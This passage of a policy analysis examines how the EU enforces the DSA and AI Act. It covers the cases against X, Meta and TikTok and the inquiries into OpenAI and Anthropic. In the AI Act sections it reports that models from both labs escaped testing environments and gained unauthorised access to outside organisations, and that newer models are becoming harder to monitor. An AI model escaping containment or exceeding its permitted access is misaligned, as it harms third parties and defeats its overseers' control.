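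No such invitation to signatories of the disinformation code is publicly known. One of the clearest failures, Google's refusal to report on measures it was still bound by, came before recognition took effect. A platform can also avoid an invitation by unsubscribing from a commitment, because it then no longer has to keep it.

Article 75, which goes further, applies once the Commission has found that a very large platform broke one of the special duties for platforms of that size, such as those on systemic risk, advert archives or research data.

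1. The platform submits an action plan for ending the infringement. The plan must include an independent audit and, "where appropriate", a commitment to take part in a code of conduct.
2. The Board gives its opinion within a month.
3. The Commission has another month to accept or reject the plan, and must take any offer to join a code into account.
4. The Commission monitors the plan, and can impose further fines or daily penalties if the platform doesn't carry it out.

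This is the closest the DSA comes to making a company sign. A platform that joined the disinformation code under such a plan could still leave by notifying the Task-force, but it would be abandoning part of a plan the Commission had accepted in place of harsher measures.

### The case against X

X is the obvious test of what happens to a company that leaves the disinformation code. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, nearly seven months after the company withdrew and 115 days after the DSA's duties began to apply to it. The Commission said it had relied on X's risk and transparency reports and on X's answers to its questions, some of them about illegal content after Hamas's attack on Israel that October.

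The proceedings covered illegal content, information manipulation, deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. They could not include a charge of leaving the code, because no article of the DSA requires a company to stay in a code.

In July 2024 the Commission gave its preliminary view that X had broken the rules on the last three of those subjects. It continued to investigate illegal content and information manipulation, as Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA* notes. The Commission issued its final decision on 5 December 2025, which Chan's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* describes as its first finding of non-compliance under the DSA.

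The Commission found three breaches:

- Under Article 25, X's blue checkmark was deceptive, because users took it as a sign that X had verified an account when the holder had simply paid for it. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, adds that the Commission thought this exposed users to scams and impersonation.
- Under Article 39, X's public archive of adverts was not transparent enough and did not work reliably.
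- Under Article 40(12), X put unnecessary obstacles in the way of researchers who wanted public data.

These charges have some bearing on disinformation, because a fake news outlet could buy a checkmark and outsiders need access to adverts and data to find out what is circulating. But none of the charges was about false posts, and X would have committed the same three breaches if it had stayed in the code.

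The charge that directly concerns disinformation has taken the longest. In July 2026, 31 months after the case opened, the Commission had still not fully completed its investigation, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). This is probably because the charge is hard to prove. An official can test an advert archive by trying to search it, but to show that X's measures against manipulation are ineffective, the official needs some idea of how much manipulation there is and how much of it better measures would prevent. The structural indicators, which the signatories never finished, were supposed to provide some of that information.

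The Commission fined X €120 million. It based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026). The DSA does not list adherence to a code among the factors for setting a fine, so in principle X's departure from the disinformation code did not increase the amount.

#### The appeal

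X appealed in February 2026, and Elon Musk has a separate case against the same decision before the EU's General Court. In September 2026 the US government asked to intervene on their side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) calls this the first challenge to a DSA enforcement decision to reach the court.

The department mainly objects that the Commission looked beyond X's corporate structure to Musk himself and his unrelated American companies. The Commission's decision refers to the turnover of everything Musk ultimately controls, or alternatively that of X Holdings. The choice matters because the maximum fine is 6% of turnover, which is €120 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion and €1.2 billion for a group ten times as large.

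President Trump had called the fine censorship, but the department's main arguments are about jurisdiction and company law. The Commission replied that it had "a solid case" and would defend it in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A ruling against the Commission on turnover would limit how much it can fine other companies with a single controlling owner. It would not settle whether officials can use a code to judge a platform's measures against disinformation, because the Commission's decision did not depend on that question.

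#### The action plan

The decision was also the first real test of Article 75. X had 60 working days to report how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit an action plan on adverts and research data, according to the announcement carried by EU Reporter. The plan did not have to cover the checkmark because Article 25 is not one of the special duties for very large platforms. X now labels accounts with the checkmark "premium" instead of "verified".

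According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to improve the search features of its advert archive and publish more information about each advert. It also promised to screen researchers' applications faster, give eligible researchers public data free of charge, and stop prohibiting them by contract from collecting such data automatically.

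The Board considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements. It had some reason to worry, as X had already replaced the audit firm that criticised its handling of systemic risk in 2024. The Commission still accepted the plan in July 2026, after clarifying several points that X must consider. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an audit.

The Commission's summary of the plan does not mention a code, although the disinformation code has its own measures on advertising and research data. The Commission may have seen no need for one, since X had promised specific repairs to specific faults. Requiring X to rejoin would also have given American critics a very good example of a supposedly voluntary code being compulsory in practice. X left the code more publicly than any other company, and it has so far been able to answer a DSA decision without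 rejoining.

### The cases against Meta and TikTok

The Commission opened its first case against TikTok in February 2024 and its first against Meta that April. Both companies had signed the disinformation code.

The Meta case was the closest to the disinformation code's subject. The Commission suspected that Facebook and Instagram were doing too little about deceptive adverts, disinformation campaigns and networks of fake accounts. On 3 December 2026, 31 months after opening the case, it published a preliminary finding about the adverts.

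Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that people in the EU saw millions of scam adverts billions of times. Some adverts used AI to impersonate public figures claiming to have made money from an investment. People who clicked usually reached a fraudulent website, so most of the danger was on the linked page, much as with the advert for a sham cancer cure.

Meta had itself identified the risk, which stayed largely the same through its first four yearly risk reports. The Commission thinks Meta should check who its advertisers are, make it easier to report large numbers of adverts, and warn banks and other trusted organisations early. Meta can still contest all of this.

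The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* concerns Meta's duties to assess and reduce risk, and does not mention Meta's commitments under the disinformation code. The code's chapter on advertising did not protect Meta from this preliminary finding, and as far as the public can tell, the Commission did not base its case on that chapter.

A code could still become relevant to Meta's case. Two weeks before the finding, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) discussed the Commission's talks with banks, platforms and others about a possible code on online scams under Article 45. If the Commission confirms the breach and such a code exists by then, the Commission could consider whether Meta's action plan should include joining it. That would be a more natural use of Article 75 than having X rejoin the disinformation code, because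 the code and the infringement would concern the same subject.

Meta settled another part of the 2024 case on 30 November 2026. The European Commission had preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta made it too difficult for users to report illegal content and to challenge decisions about their own posts. Meta has four months to carry out the changes it offered, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

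Unlike commitments in a code, these commitments have been made binding by the Commission. Meta risks a fine of up to 6% of turnover if it breaks one, and it can't drop them by sending in a new subscription document. The DSA can therefore make a company's promise enforceable, but only in an individual case and usually after the Commission has put some pressure on the company.

A second Meta case, opened in May 2024, concerns the services' effects on young people. It led to a preliminary finding in July 2026 on design features that encourage addictive use (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*).

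The Commission also made preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026, on addictive design in February, the protection of minors in July and "rabbit holes" in November. In a rabbit hole, TikTok's main feed shows people more and more of the same kind of video. The November finding was about videos on sadness, self-harm and body image (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). Officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social network's engagement-based recommendation system.

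If the Commission can prove that a feed leads sad teenagers to more and more sad videos, it may be able to use similar evidence on disinformation, to show that a feed leads people from one false story to the next.

The Commission opened a separate case against TikTok about elections in December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election. It is investigating whether TikTok dealt properly with political advertising and with attempts to manipulate its recommendations. A month after the case opened, TikTok left the disinformation code's chapter on political advertising. This did not end the advertising part of the case, because the DSA duties at issue applied regardless.

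| Company and subject | Opened | Latest known step | Months between, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmark, adverts and research data | December 2023 | Fine, December 2025 | 24 |
| X: illegal content and information manipulation | December 2023 | Still open in July 2026 | 31 |
| TikTok: advert archive | February 2024 | Binding commitments, December 2025 | 22 |
| TikTok: "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | Preliminary finding, November 2026 | 33 |
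| Meta: reporting content and complaints | April 2024 | Binding commitments, November 2026 | 31 |
| Meta: scam adverts | April 2024 | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | 31 |
| Meta: addictive design | May 2024 | Preliminary finding, July 2026 | 26 |

### Whether signing made a difference

The Commission has fined at least three companies under the DSA: X, Temu and AliExpress. None was a signatory of the disinformation code at the time. The Commission's cases against Meta and TikTok have led to preliminary findings and settlements. These cases are too few and too different to show whether signing protects a company.

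Temu and AliExpress are shopping sites. Chávarri (2026), in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, reports that AliExpress's fine, more than four times X's, was for failing to control the sale of unsafe or illegal products. Signing a code on disinformation would not have helped with that. X is therefore the only fined company for which the code was clearly relevant, which is too few to establish a pattern.

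The best comparison is between TikTok, a signatory, and X, a former signatory. The Commission had made preliminary findings against both over their advert archives under Article 39. TikTok offered improvements, which the Commission made binding on 5 December 2025, the same day it fined X. But any very large platform can offer commitments, whether or not it has signed a code. Companies that want good relations with regulators are probably more likely both to sign codes and to settle cases, in which case that attitude, rather than the signature, would explain the lighter treatment.

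Meta and TikTok faced the same charge as X over research data, although both had signed the disinformation code. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that the two companies had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. The code has a chapter on that subject, and both companies had accepted measures from it.

The idea that leaving the code attracts attention has slightly more support. Věra Jourová had promised that the Commission would scrutinise Twitter vigorously, and the case against X was the first to open. However, the first TikTok case came only two months later and the first Meta case about four months later. If leaving made a difference, it may have moved X ahead of other companies already in line for investigation. Musk's staff cuts and the spread of illegal content in October 2023 could easily explain the two-month gap.

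The count could also change quickly. If the Commission confirms its findings on scam adverts and fines Meta, a signatory could receive a much larger penalty than X did, simply because Meta's turnover is much larger. Better evidence would come from the Commission's internal records of why it opened one case before another, or from cases in which two similar platforms broke the same duty and both refused to settle.

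### From a request to a fine under the AI Act

The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models during the first year those duties applied. The AI Office's promise to assume that signatories were acting in good faith was therefore less of an advantage than it sounds, because companies outside the code could not be fined either. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the supervision in that period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

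The Commission's powers started on 2 August 2026. The main steps are:

1. The AI Office can talk to the provider informally and then formally request documents or information.
2. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.
3. Under Article 93 it can ask the provider to comply with its duties or, if the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern, to reduce a systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.
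4. Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the Act.

The Commission can fine a company before completing every step if the company refuses a request for information, answers it misleadingly or denies access to a model. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make that offer binding, much as it did with Meta under the DSA.

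The AI Act's power to remove a model is much stronger than the DSA's power to ban a platform. Peers explains that a platform can, in effect, be banned only if it refuses to remove illegal content and a court is involved. The AI Act lets the Commission ask for a model's withdrawal where it considers this necessary and appropriate.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €100 million could in principle be fined 15% of it, five times the maximum share for a company above that threshold.

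#### How code commitments affect the fine

Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine. The DSA's provisions on fines do not mention codes. Article 101 does not specify a discount, or even require that the commitments count in the company's favour, though most people have taken it to mean that signatories will pay less.

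Suppose two laboratories release similar models without testing whether they can help with biological weapons. One had signed the safety chapter and promised the test in its safety framework, while the other had signed nothing. A smaller fine for the signatory would be odd, because it broke a promise that the other laboratory never made. The promise would also make it harder for the signatory to claim that it skipped the test by innocent mistake, which matters because the Commission can fine a company only if it was at least negligent.

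The case for a reduced fine is stronger when a signatory has kept nearly all its commitments but made a mistake in one, because its other work under the code would be evidence that it took the duty seriously. The Commission hasn't yet fined a model provider, so nobody knows how it will treat either kind of signatory.

### The first requests and the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. By Mätzler's account, the requests were based on the assumption that a provider had either signed the GPAI code or was complying with its three chapters in another way. If the AI Office shares that view, it is using the code as a checklist for all providers, although non-signatories only have to meet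 the duties in the Act.

The AI Office also opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for reports from businesses that build on other companies' models. These could be as useful as the requests, because an employee who knows that a laboratory skipped a promised test can now tell the AI Office, and outsiders have few other ways of finding out under the GPAI code.

Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed all three chapters of the code, were the first serious test of the new powers. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

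Both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the AI Office had asked providers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

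In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including the number of incidents and how they had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. According to Uuk's summary, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions closely match the subjects of the safety chapter, which also covers assessing risk, securing models and reporting incidents.

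Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. So as of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company.

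Signing the code evidently didn't protect OpenAI and Anthropic from questions, but this doesn't mean that signing made them targets. They had publicly disclosed serious incidents, which the AI Office would have had to ask about whether or not they had signed. Other laboratories might respond to the inquiries by disclosing less. The Commission could reduce that risk by treating early and complete disclosure as a reason for a smaller fine.

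### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The largest legal obstacle is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiries as a test of whether the law covers models that escape during testing, and some lawyers think it does not.

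The plain wording of the exemption supports the lawyers, since both incidents happened during tests. Its purpose also supports them to some extent, because lawmakers did not want to regulate every laboratory experiment, and most experiments harm no one outside the laboratory.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg argued that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support, because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have very little effect if nothing before release could count. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model that enters a real company's systems is operating in real-world conditions, although this provision seems to have been written for planned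 trials rather than escapes.

The outcome could depend on whether the company was testing a model it already sold in the EU. If so, it would struggle to rely on an exemption for work done before a model reaches the market. The exemption is a much better defence if the model was unreleased, but the Commission could then try to rely on the company's duties for its existing models, for instance by arguing that the incident revealed poor security across the whole laboratory.

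This dispute also matters for the GPAI code. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the safety chapter, which covers a good deal of work before release. If a court held that the Act does not apply to escapes during testing, no statutory duty would back the companies' promises about that stage, and breaking one would bring little more than bad publicity. The ruling would also strengthen Meta's argument that the code went beyond the Act, which was part of its reason for refusing to sign in 2025.

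### The AI Office's pace and resources

Some of the pressure on the Commission comes from people who want it to act faster. The civil-society groups behind the November open letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted the means to check what companies declare. They also asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where needed, to fine companies and remove models from the market.

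Staffing limits how much of this the AI Office can do. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but the office also promotes AI research and industry, so only some of them supervise models. The companies they supervise can hire far more specialists and pay them better. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models, and it can bring in outside experts for an evaluation. Both add expertise, but a small permanent team would still struggle to follow several laboratories at once.

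Virkkunen defended the Commission's pace in October, saying that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules", and the record supports her. The AI Office sent its first requests within a month of its powers starting, and a formal investigation in December 2026 or January 2027 would come four to six months after that start. By comparison, the Commission took almost four months to open its first DSA case, against X.

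The later stages are more worrying. The Commission took two years to fine X for three fairly simple breaches, and the harder part of that case has gone on even longer. If an AI Act case opened in December 2026 and also took two years, it would end around December 2028. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably have replaced the models involved several times. A fine might still deter them from taking similar risks again. To deal with a dangerous model while people are using it, the AI Office would have to use its power to restrict or withdraw the model, which it is not yet publicly known to have done.
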